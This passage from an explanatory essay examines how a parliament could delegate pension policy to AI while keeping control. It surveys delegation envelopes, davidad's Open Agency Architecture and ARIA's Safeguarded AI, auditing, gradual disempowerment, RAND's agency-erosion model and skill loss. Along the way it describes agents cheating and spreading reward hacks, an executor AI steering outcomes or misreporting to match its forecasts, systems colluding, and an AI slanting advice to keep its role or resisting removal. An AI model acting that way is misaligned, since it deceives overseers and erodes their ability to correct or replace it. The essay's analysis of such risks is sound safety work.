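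Gray Swan's percentages are not error rates for pension payments, because most of those payments are routine. The gap between the best and worst models shows that developers can greatly reduce cheating. OpenAI caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and the model it released in November had the lowest cheating rate. Overeagerness may be a bigger problem for users than outright cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified complaints about agents, of which 43% concern overeagerness and 6% concern this kind of cheating.

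Parliament can limit overeagerness by stating in advance what the AI may do alone. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this set of permitted actions a delegation envelope. An action falls inside it only if it passes four tests, which cover the agent's task, the evidence it may use, the methods it may follow and the authority it acts under. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the edge, and must refer the matter to someone or do nothing outside it. More serious actions need more certainty that they pass all four tests. The pension AI might grant any exemption that the records clearly support, ask an official about doubtful ones, and never stop a pension by itself. Armesto and Kolb's framework is untested, and they point out that an authorized action can still follow a bad rule.

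### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on a government website.

Diella had hardly any power despite its title, unlike Robodebt's software, which set debts for hundreds of thousands of people. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, but gave Diella no authority of its own to award or sign contracts. Rama said Diella would take over decisions on tenders step by step. The state agency that had built Diella with Microsoft kept control of the software. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender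 rigging that didn't involve any decision by Diella. Even an incorruptible program would be little protection if the people who run it could change its criteria or data.

### When the forecaster also executes

The pension AI has a further power that neither of those systems had, because it carries out policies whose effects it has predicted. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave the name performative prediction to cases where using a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use that model. The model's performative risk is then

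PR(θ) = the average error of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict D(θ), the data that its own forecasts help to produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the forecasts affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex.

A stable model can still be a bad guide. Suppose employers will adapt their workplaces for older staff only if they expect most of the 533,000 people affected by the reform to stay in work. If employers adapt, 70% of those people find jobs, and if they don't, 40% do. Either figure would come true if published as the forecast, because 70% would lead employers to adapt and 40% would discourage them. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecast, but about 160,000 more people would have work if the higher one were published.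 The AI could do a lot of good by publishing it, but parliament should know that both forecasts were available.

An executor can influence the result more directly. If the AI has forecast that 9% of pensioners will be poor and the figure is heading for 10%, it has to lower the count by 80,000 for its forecast to be right. It could do this by finding pensioners who haven't claimed all they are entitled to, which would be a good outcome, but it could also move some pensioners into hostels that the poverty survey doesn't cover. If poverty were heading for 7%, an AI rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to let it rise to 9%. Developers should therefore reward the executor for good results and the forecaster for accurate predictions, and they can't keep those incentives separate within one system with a single goal.

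The AI would also supply the figures parliament uses to judge it. A report of 9% could mean that the policy worked, that the AI found another way to hit the target, or that it misreported the result. Members could not tell which from the report alone.

### Proof within a model

The most developed answer to these problems is the Open Agency Architecture, which David Dalrymple (davidad) set out in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted to end what he calls the acute risk period, when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. That is a larger goal than pension reform, but his design divides the work in a similar way.

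1. **Model.** AI services help people to build a formal model of the world, and people review each part of it.
2. **Elicit.** Other AI services help stakeholders to express what they want in the model's language.
3. **Plan.** An AI searches for policies that do well by those wishes.
4. **Bargain.** A program works out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder. It picks one that nobody could improve on for themselves without making somebody else worse off.
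5. **Review.** Stakeholders read reports on this policy and on the status quo, and vote on whether to go ahead.
6. **Act.** The chosen policy hands out narrow tasks with time limits, while many separate programs estimate the state of the world, which makes tampering harder.

Before anything happens in the real world, a checking program must also prove that the policy stays within agreed limits. The proof uses a whole set of models, because nobody knows which is right. If C is the set and ε a small allowed risk, the requirement is

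P(the policy stays within the limits, according to M) ≥ 1 − ε, for every model M in C

In the pension example, a later retirement age saves 11.7 billion in pensions and brings in up to 4.3 billion in contributions, depending on how many of the people affected find work. If that share ranges from 50% to 90% across the models in C, the scheme gains at least 13.9 billion. The AI can then prove that the scheme will gain at least 13.5 billion, but not that it will gain at least 15 billion.

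The plan depends on two hypotheses. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people and AI can build a purely descriptive model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that a group of humans fully understands. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that there are conditions on the future that humans can understand, that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely if met, and that some policy can feasibly meet. The second hypothesis doesn't require anyone to write down everything people value. The conditions davidad has in mind limit the worst harms and require a minimum of good, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

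If the forecasts came from a model that people could read and understand, it would be much harder for an AI to foresee something and not report it. davidad would discard whatever the AI has learned that people can't understand, even though this could make the forecasts less accurate. The vote is less satisfactory because stakeholders can only accept or reject one policy, much like the Oregon voters whose schools might close if they refused a budget. Unlike an Oregon superintendent, the bargaining program works from the stakeholders' stated wishes and has no preferences of its own.

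### Is the model good enough?

A guarantee proved from a model can fail if the model is wrong. If only 30% of older workers find jobs, the pension scheme gains 13.0 billion, less than the guaranteed 13.5 billion, even though every step of the proof was correct. Adding more pessimistic models to the set makes such a failure less likely but weakens the guarantee. If the set allows for nobody finding work, the AI can guarantee only 11.7 billion. Widening the range of job figures also won't account for the cost of disability benefits if all the models leave them out. A commenter on davidad's post added that a system capable of finding such policies also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, meaning that a powerful search is likely to find the places where the model is wrong.

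davidad once made the same objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI. He now thinks that people can plausibly make good enough maps of the world, though probably only by using sets of models that allow for risks of unknown probability. He also expects that if one of his hypotheses is false, this will become clear before anyone deploys the system, so that the plan would flop without causing a catastrophe.

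This reply works better for machines than for societies. Engineers can test a model of a power grid against many years of measurements and design the grid to match it, but nobody can make pensioners behave like a model, and they may change their plans when they read the forecast. A proof would still be very useful for the parts of the reform that depend on rules and arithmetic. It could guarantee, for example, that the software never pays less than the legal minimum. Tests on past cases might miss a fault like Robodebt's, but an attempt to prove that debts always matched fortnightly earnings would have failed, because the software used averages.

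### Safeguarded AI in 2026

davidad's proposal became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA. Its basic parts are the three components that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes: a formal specification, a world model and a verifier. As ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) explained, the goal was a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits when they balanced electricity grids or improved clinical trials.

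The programme has since moved away from that goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He saw less need to pay for specialised AI that could write models and proofs, since general models would soon be able to do it. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into better tools for everyone. It also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and davidad is now a technical adviser.

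In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which will end in late 2027, still funds work on how affected groups could bargain over acceptable risks. Ammann acknowledges that when AI produces the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine very carefully. For complex fields such as macroeconomics, she suggests that the aim may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent. A pension model could be consistent and still be wrong about how many older workers find jobs.

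The idea may still be workable, and AI that writes proofs quickly makes part of it easier than it was in 2022. But a parliament that wanted a gatekeeper for its pension reform in 2026 could not get one from this programme.

### Separate systems for separate jobs

Parliament could start sooner with a simpler arrangement, in which different systems forecast, execute and audit. This extends Lippmann's rule that the people who find the facts should not also administer. The forecaster would have no control over payments, so it could make its predictions come true only by publishing them. The auditor would collect its own data. A random survey of 2,000 pensioners, including those in hostels, would measure a poverty rate of about 9% to within roughly 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal the error if the executor reported 9% when the true rate was 12%.

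Armesto and Kolb give a reason to check whole sequences of actions as well as single steps. An organisation may let one person draft a payment and another approve it, but forbid the same person to do both. A pension AI that divides its work among many agents could break such a rule even if no single agent did anything forbidden.

Separate systems can still collude. davidad expects this of two superintelligent systems that only have to deal with each other, and puts more trust in large, carefully designed groups. Agents also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An auditor should therefore keep its findings about successful cheats out of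 the records that other agents read.

Separation requires much less scientific knowledge than the Open Agency Architecture. It doesn't need a complete model of society, and an auditor who looks at real pensioners can find harms that every model left out. But an audit finds harms after they have happened, while a proof can prevent some of them. The two approaches work well together, with proofs for the fixed rules of payment and independent audits for everything that depends on how people behave.

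Separation also has drawbacks. A forecaster that never handles claims learns less about how a policy works in practice, and when something fails, the systems' developers can blame each other. Putting the jobs in different organisations is not enough either. In Australia, one department made social security policy and another ran Robodebt, and the commission found that both had misled the ombudsman. The scheme ended after claimants, legal aid lawyers and journalists had challenged it for years and a court case forced the government to defend its method. An auditor of the pension AI would need similar independence and the power to demand the system's logs, publish its findings without the executor's consent, and take a claimant's case to court.

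## Taking the power back

An auditor who finds that the pension AI misreads the law can publish the finding, but parliament has to act on it. Parliament's last resort is to end the arrangement. If members could do that next year, they have some control over the system even while they follow its advice. Otherwise, they depend on the goodwill of its developer.

### How the exit could close

Parliament always has the legal right to repeal the arrangement, but using that right may become harder every year. The officials who once ran the scheme retire, change jobs or forget the rules. If the scheme loses a tenth of them each year, 35% remain after ten years and 12% after twenty. Organisations disappear as well. A finance ministry has little reason to pay for its own pension model if the AI's is better, and universities have little reason to train actuaries if nobody hires them.

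Competition with other governments adds pressure to leave decisions to the AI. If a neighbouring government lets its AI adjust contribution rates every month without a vote, and its economy grows faster, members will hear that their own votes lead to job losses.

The AI may also advise on its own renewal. Members of parliament will want to know what would happen if they ended the arrangement, and the AI has the best model for predicting that. If it predicts a disaster, parliament will renew the arrangement, and nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. Overly gloomy forecasts about rejected pension packages go uncorrected for the same reason, but an overly gloomy forecast about renewal also keeps the AI in its role.

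Ordinary budget decisions could then keep parliament from taking the power back. Suppose another arrangement would be worth 1 billion more a year for ten years, and switching to it today would cost 4 billion. Parliament would gain 6 billion. If the cost rises by 1 billion a year as the people and organisations needed for the switch disappear, it reaches 10 billion after six years and the gain is gone. Parliament has lost a real choice, even though the AI never resisted and nobody broke a rule.

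### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this worry to whole societies. They call the process gradual disempowerment, to distinguish it from a sudden AI takeover.

1. AI increasingly replaces human work and thinking in the economy, culture and government.
2. This weakens the direct ways people control those systems, such as voting and choosing what to buy.
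3. It also removes an indirect form of control. Economies and states have had to serve people's interests to some extent because they could not function without them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Economic power affects culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend.
5. People could eventually lose their influence over society for good, which would be an existential catastrophe even if they survived.

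Twenty million workers whose contributions fund a pension scheme have indirect control over it. The people running it can't ignore them for long, because workers can strike or leave the country. If taxes on AI companies paid for everything instead, workers could still vote but would lose that leverage.

In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everybody would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to its owners, who are human. Heads of government and of AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to prevent it. So he thinks the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from the ones people meant to give it, or end with a few people holding most of the power.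 He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

Kulveit replied that owning something or holding an office doesn't guarantee real influence. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name. His medieval predecessors had a large say in the customs duties and could spend the money, but he has little say over either. Kulveit expects government AIs to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally lead them, so those people would end up approving whatever the institution produced. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example of the monarchy supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not the idea that people lose power without a fight.

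Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for an AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks people could still be disempowered with such systems. He agrees that this wouldn't happen if "aligned" meant that the AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks even alignment in Kulveit's sense would remove most of the danger.

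They also disagree about competition. One defender of the argument imagines two teams of people and AIs, where only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Team A wins, and its people are no longer in charge. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and the result does depend on the assumption that only one can. That may be realistic in a war, but a country can survive with a slower pension system than its rivals have.

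Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, resist and change their minds, and he expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Robodebt is evidence for his view, since claimants, lawyers and journalists challenged the scheme for years until the government conceded a test case. But that harm was visible on a bill, and people may resist a system less if it makes their lives easier.

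Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even extensive delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore human influence. This test is useful because anyone can check whether such ways exist today without first predicting the future.

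### Which steps depend on a misaligned AI

Much of the process can happen with an AI that does exactly what people ask.

| Step | Does it take a misaligned AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials lose their skills | No | They stop practising |
| The old organisations close | No | Closing them saves money |
| Governments delegate to keep up with rivals | No | People make this choice under pressure |
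| People's aims drift towards what the AI recommends | No | Honest advice also affects what people want |
| Most people lose influence to a few | No | The AI may serve its owners faithfully |
| The AI gives slanted advice about its own renewal | Usually | Its training may reward renewal, or its developer may profit from it |
| Those few lose control too | Disputed | Davidson thinks so; Kulveit does not |
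| The AI resists removal | Yes, unless someone orders it to | Its operators may want to keep power |

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI can follow people's intentions and still leave them with less say over their future, because its recommendations influence what they intend next. In their simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were very simple, so this shows only that the effect is possible. Mitelut and colleagues would make preserving human agency a separate goal for AI, because they don't expect obedience to preserve it.

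A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* responded to a similar argument by saying that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. It wouldn't resist removal and probably wouldn't give slanted advice, but a parliament that switched off a perfectly corrigible pension AI would still need somebody to pay the pensions.

### The RAND model

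In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND in April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux propose a way to measure how far the process has gone. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, to look at decisive coalitions. By the standard definition, a coalition is decisive for option x over option y if the group picks x over y whenever every member of the coalition prefers x, no matter what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

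In a committee of five legislators that decides by majority, any three, four or five members are decisive, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of three are minimal. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures, which work like this for the committee.

- **Distribution** is how decisive coalitions are spread across the group and its choices. Here it is even, because each legislator belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions.
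- **Minimal size** is the number of members in the smallest decisive coalition, in this case three.
- **Composition** is who belongs to the minimal coalitions. Here they are all human.

People can lose agency in three ways. In disenfranchisement, fewer humans take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AIs join the group that decides. In AI agenda control, AIs determine which options the humans see. The table applies each of these to the committee.

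| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | How many are all human |
|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10, with three members each | 10 |
| Three humans, after two lose their seats | 3, with two members each | 3 |
| Three humans and two AIs | 10, with three members each | 1 |
| Two humans and three AIs that always agree | 1, made up of the three AIs | 0 |
| Five humans, but only an AI can list packages | 10, each with three humans and the AI | 0 |

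No single measure catches every loss. When two AIs replace two legislators, minimal size stays at three, yet only one of the ten minimal coalitions is still all human. If the two AIs always agree, they need just one human to win, while the humans can win without them only if all three agree. When an AI controls the list, minimal size rises from three to four, which looks like a broader agreement. In fact the AI has gained a veto, since a package that all five legislators want can't pass unless the AI lists it. (The theorem on agenda setters suggests that a setter with a goal could do more than veto.)

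In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee with three AIs that always agree has reached this state, although two humans still vote. If such a coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator in the sense of social choice theory. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) restates Arrow's impossibility theorem. With a finite number of voters and at least three options, a dictatorship is the only method of ranking options that always respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options without regard to the rest. The theorem gives no reason to expect the dictator to be an AI.

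Ending up with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for everything is not always a bad sign. Five humans who must all agree also have only one such coalition, the whole committee. Telling a very cautious democracy from rule by AI therefore requires knowing who is in the coalition.

The mathematics shows that the end state exists and gives a way to track movement towards it, but it doesn't show that any real society is moving that way or that the change would be irreversible. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives separate reasons to think it would be irreversible: AIs in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many systems at once would be expensive. These reasons are plausible, but they are claims about AI and institutions that need their own evidence.

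To use the measures, somebody also has to know which coalitions are decisive. A committee's rules make this clear, but a ministry whose officials informally follow an AI has no such rules. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. Override rates alone are ambiguous, but trends in all three would be more informative. He worries that millions of individually sensible delegations could together mean that "no human is really deciding anything".

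Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for important matters. The committee of three humans and two AIs would satisfy a rule that every decisive coalition must include a human, even though the AIs could win with the support of any one of the three humans. Requiring a human majority in every decisive coalition would prevent this. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which depends partly on how quickly people lose the necessary skills.

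### Do people lose the skills?

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres where doctors began using AI in late 2021 to help find growths during colonoscopies. They used it for some examinations and not for others. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

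This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the AI made the doctors less skilled. Nobody randomised when the centres started using it, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also much busier, and tired doctors may miss more. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Unless the AI was making detection worse, something else had probably changed. The study also didn't test whether the doctors' detection rate would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

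Older evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of pension officials, those who have relied on AI for years might still be able to process a claim but miss a fault in a forecast.

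Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin later studied whether people acquire a new skill when they learn it with an AI's help. In their experiment, reported in January 2026, 52 software developers, mostly junior, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. New pension officials could likewise work beside an AI for years without learning the job, depending on how they use it.

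Better AI may make this problem worse. In a model by researchers at MIT, individual learning maintains a shared stock of knowledge, but people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good answers. Moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit, while very accurate AI can discourage so much learning that shared knowledge falls past a tipping point. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the better a pension AI works, the harder it could be to stop using it.

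### Depending on a system and still changing it

Societies already depend on many systems they couldn't run by hand, such as national power grids. Governments still close power stations, change suppliers and rewrite the rules. To do this, they need an alternative and people who can judge it, but they don't need to be able to do everything manually.

The Netherlands went further and returned to paper ballots and red pencils. By 2006 nearly all Dutch voters used voting machines. That year campaigners showed how easily someone could tamper with one, and the government later withdrew its approval of the machines. Institutions can also revive lapsed skills. The US Naval Academy took navigation by the stars out of its formal curriculum in 1998 and brought it back in the 2015–16 academic year, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

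These cases show that dependence doesn't always remove control. But both had advantages that the pension scheme might lack. The older methods were simple, and other countries and sailors still used them. The Dutch campaigners could also examine a voting machine without relying on it for information, while a parliament might get most of its evidence about the pension AI from the AI itself.

On the other hand, several companies now sell capable AI models, so parliament could probably replace its pension AI with a rival more easily than it could replace a human ministry. Switching would solve a dispute with one developer, but not a fault that all the leading models share. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and correct it, with AI's help. This argument is strong when AI runs a single scheme, but weaker if AI runs most of the economy, the media and the state at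 once, because earlier reversals happened in societies where people still ran everything else.

### Keeping a way back

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so the arrangement ends if legislators do nothing. Its record is mixed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Texas has had more success with a commission that has reviewed state agencies since 1977, usually every twelve years, and legislators there have abolished or merged dozens of them. The commission has its own staff, so legislators don't have to rely on an agency's own account of how useful it is.

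A sunset clause could even backfire. If nobody could pay pensions without the AI, pensioners would go unpaid if the law expired. The developer could then demand almost any terms for renewal, just as Oregon's school superintendents could win large budgets when the alternative was a closed school. Parliament should therefore make expiry less drastic. For example, the AI could immediately lose its forecasting role and its discretion over how to carry out policies, but keep paying existing pensions under frozen rules for two years while a replacement took over.

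Exercises without the system would show whether that is realistic. Ireland's health service had to work without its computers in May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut them down. Hospitals returned to paper and cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months. A planned exercise would do far less harm. Once a year, one region could decide new pension claims without AI for two weeks, while a parliamentary committee drafted a reform with an independent team. Two weeks can't reproduce the strain of a whole year, and governments may ignore what they learn. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 but still hadn't finished much of the recommended work when Covid-19 arrived.

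Keeping staff is the most useful of these measures, provided that they do real work. In the pension example, about 400,000 people reach retirement age each year. A team of 200 officials could decide a random 5% of their claims, or 100 claims each, without seeing the AI's answers. At 60,000 per official, the team would cost 12 million a year, less than 0.01% of the 160 billion that workers contribute. Auditors could also compare the officials' decisions with the AI's.

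Keeping even a few skilled officials is worth much more than keeping none. If each official could train four recruits a year, and the recruits could then do the same, a team of 200 would grow to 1,000 after one year, 5,000 after two and 25,000 after three. A team of eight would take about two years longer to reach the same size. If nobody were left, training would have to start from old manuals.

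A small group of modellers who make forecasts without the pension AI could likewise preserve the skills parliament needs to make its own choices. Ministers looking for savings may see both teams as waste, because they are mainly useful in an emergency that may never come. Parliament should therefore set their minimum size in law and have the auditor test them. It should also hold the yearly exercise a few months before each sunset vote, so that members know whether pensions would be paid more slowly or not at all if they ended the arrangement.

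## Whether better outcomes justify less control

Independent officials and yearly exercises cost money, and people who keep the final say will sometimes use it badly. Suppose parliament lets its safeguards lapse, and for twenty years members approve whatever the pension AI proposes. Poverty among pensioners falls from 9% to 3%, borrowing stops, and most people are content. Parliament has lost control, but philosophers have disagreed since ancient Athens about whether that matters when the results are good.

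### Plato's navigator

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a badly run ship. The owner is bigger and stronger than everyone else aboard, but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has studied navigation, and they call the one person who understands the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thought that ruling was a skill, like navigation or medicine, and that people should leave it to those who have mastered it.

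An AI could meet some of Plato's requirements for rulers better than a philosopher could. Plato worried that rulers would enrich themselves, so he denied his guardians private property. He also thought the people least eager to rule would do it best. An AI owns nothing and has no family to favour, though its developer may have plenty to gain.

The political theorist Michael Walzer replied to Plato in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that passengers choose their destination before they entrust themselves to a navigator. The simulate-and-execute arrangement divides the roles in the same way. Plato would have rejected it, because he believed that true rulers also know what is good. An excellent forecasting record shows that a pension AI has the navigator's kind of knowledge, but it is no evidence that the AI knows how many euros of a worker's wages a year of someone else's retirement is worth.

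### More power for people who know more

John Stuart Mill wanted nearly every adult to vote but thought some should have more votes than others. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he suggested giving extra votes to employers, foremen, members of the professions and graduates, and holding an examination through which poor people could earn them too. But he thought the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everybody else. Britain gave some graduates and business owners a second vote until 1948.

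Mill's limit would rule out the pension AI's position after twenty years, and in the same book he rejected rule by a perfect despot. He imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Even if the despot made no mistakes, he argued, the people would stop developing their own abilities, because nobody thinks hard about matters they can't affect. This objection applies at least as well to an AI, which could manage far more than any king. It is weaker if the AI runs only the pension scheme, since few citizens spend much time on pension policy now, and they can develop their judgement at work or in local politics.

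The American philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for epistocracy, which gives more political power to those who know more. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to a jury. It would be wrong to make a defendant accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand the case. Voters also impose decisions on other people, and most know little about politics because they have little reason to learn when one vote hardly ever changes a result. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent government. He values democracy as a tool and would replace it if trials showed that another system worked better.

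One of his proposals, enlightened preference voting, comes close to using an AI. Everybody votes, gives some personal details and answers a short quiz on political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had passed the quiz. Here is how that might work for a rise in pension contributions.

| Age group | Share of voters | Support for the rise | Share who pass the quiz | Support among those who pass |
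|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 35% | 20% | 55% |
| 50 and over | 50% | 56% | 40% | 50% |

In an ordinary vote, the rise gets 45.5% and fails. The estimate for an informed public is

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5%

so the rise becomes law. Nobody loses the vote, and the method corrects for the fact that older people are more likely to pass. But it assumes that people who pass differ from others of the same age only in what they know. If they are also richer, the estimate mistakes the interests of the rich for knowledge. Statisticians can correct for income as well, but they can't correct for a difference that nobody has measured.

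An AI could interview each citizen instead of giving them a quiz, and predict what they would want after a month of study. But nobody could check the predictions unless some citizens actually studied for a month. Brennan's reasons for preferring informed voters to ordinary voters would also be reasons for preferring an AI to informed voters, if the AI decided more competently than they would.

### Knowing better and being the boss

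In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, which is more than most critics of expert rule accept. But he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. "You might be correct," he replies to the expert, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know that a patient should eat less salt, but has no right to order her to do it.

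Estlund argues that a government has authority only if its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't count as qualified, but qualified views can still differ widely. Any plan to give more power to the wise has to specify who they are, and some people with qualified views will reasonably object to the choice. If the plan picks graduates, for example, they may share the prejudices of their class. Even if the plan corrects for every known bias, critics can suspect others that nobody has identified.

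Estlund still cares about results. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but it would be a terrible way to make laws. He thinks democracy has authority because it tends to do better than chance, and better than any other system that is acceptable to all qualified points of view. An expert government that got even better results would lack authority if it were unacceptable to some of those points of view.

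Brennan objects that majority rule also forces people to obey laws they reasonably reject, so equal votes need a justification as much as unequal ones do. Estlund answers that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that somebody else has better judgement.

An AI that beat every human forecaster for decades would weaken one part of Estlund's argument. Denying that its forecasts were better would be as unreasonable as denying that a calculator adds better than a person. But better forecasts would not give the AI authority over people. Chess programs play far better than any grandmaster, and no player has a duty to play the programs' moves. People could also still reasonably disagree with the AI about forecasts for 2060 and about fairness, because there is no track record to settle either dispute.

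Estlund allows one exception that could cover machines. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger must obey even if he hasn't agreed to, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. An AI coordinating an evacuation might have the same authority until the evacuation ended. The exception is harder to apply to a pension reform, because there is time to ask people first.

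### Decisions that people can't follow

John Danaher turned Estlund's objection against machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). His argument has three steps.

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and can understand how it came about.
2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms whose workings people can't follow.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if it improves them.

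Danaher distinguishes secrecy, which a company can end by publishing its code, from opacity, which remains if nobody can understand the code. He considers two responses and doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value. Governments could resist by limiting the use of algorithms, which would mean giving up better results. Or people could try to keep up by using technology to watch the algorithms or to improve their own minds. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that trees and cats will still be there but nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

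John Zerilli and colleagues answered in 2019 that this kind of worry often applies a double standard, since nobody can follow what happens in a judge's brain either. A judge has to give reasons at a level that other people can discuss, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask the same of an algorithm. Modern AI can give such reasons fluently, but they may not match whatever produced its decision. Human reasons have this fault too, but a minister who gives false ones may lose office, and an appeal court can overturn a judge.

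In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out that legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court all presuppose human officials. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, and subject them to checks and balances. They mean this to describe what the systems do, not to imply that AI is conscious or a person. This classification would help courts notice power that no statute grants, but an AI can't be shamed or removed from office. A named person would still have to answer for each system, because otherwise its developer could blame an actor that nobody can punish.

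Henrik Skaug Sætra went further in 2020, in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He considered objections based on participation, transparency and accountability, and concluded that none of them defeats the case for rule by AI if people control society's fundamental goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. These conditions resemble the simulate-and-execute arrangement, and parliament gave them up in the twenty-year example.

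Danaher's standard is too strict if it requires every citizen to understand every decision, since hardly anyone can follow a finance ministry's pension model today. But some people outside the ministry can, and they can tell everyone else when something is wrong. A pension AI would threaten legitimacy much more if nobody independent of it could follow its reasoning and report problems.

### Can a varied group beat the best expert?

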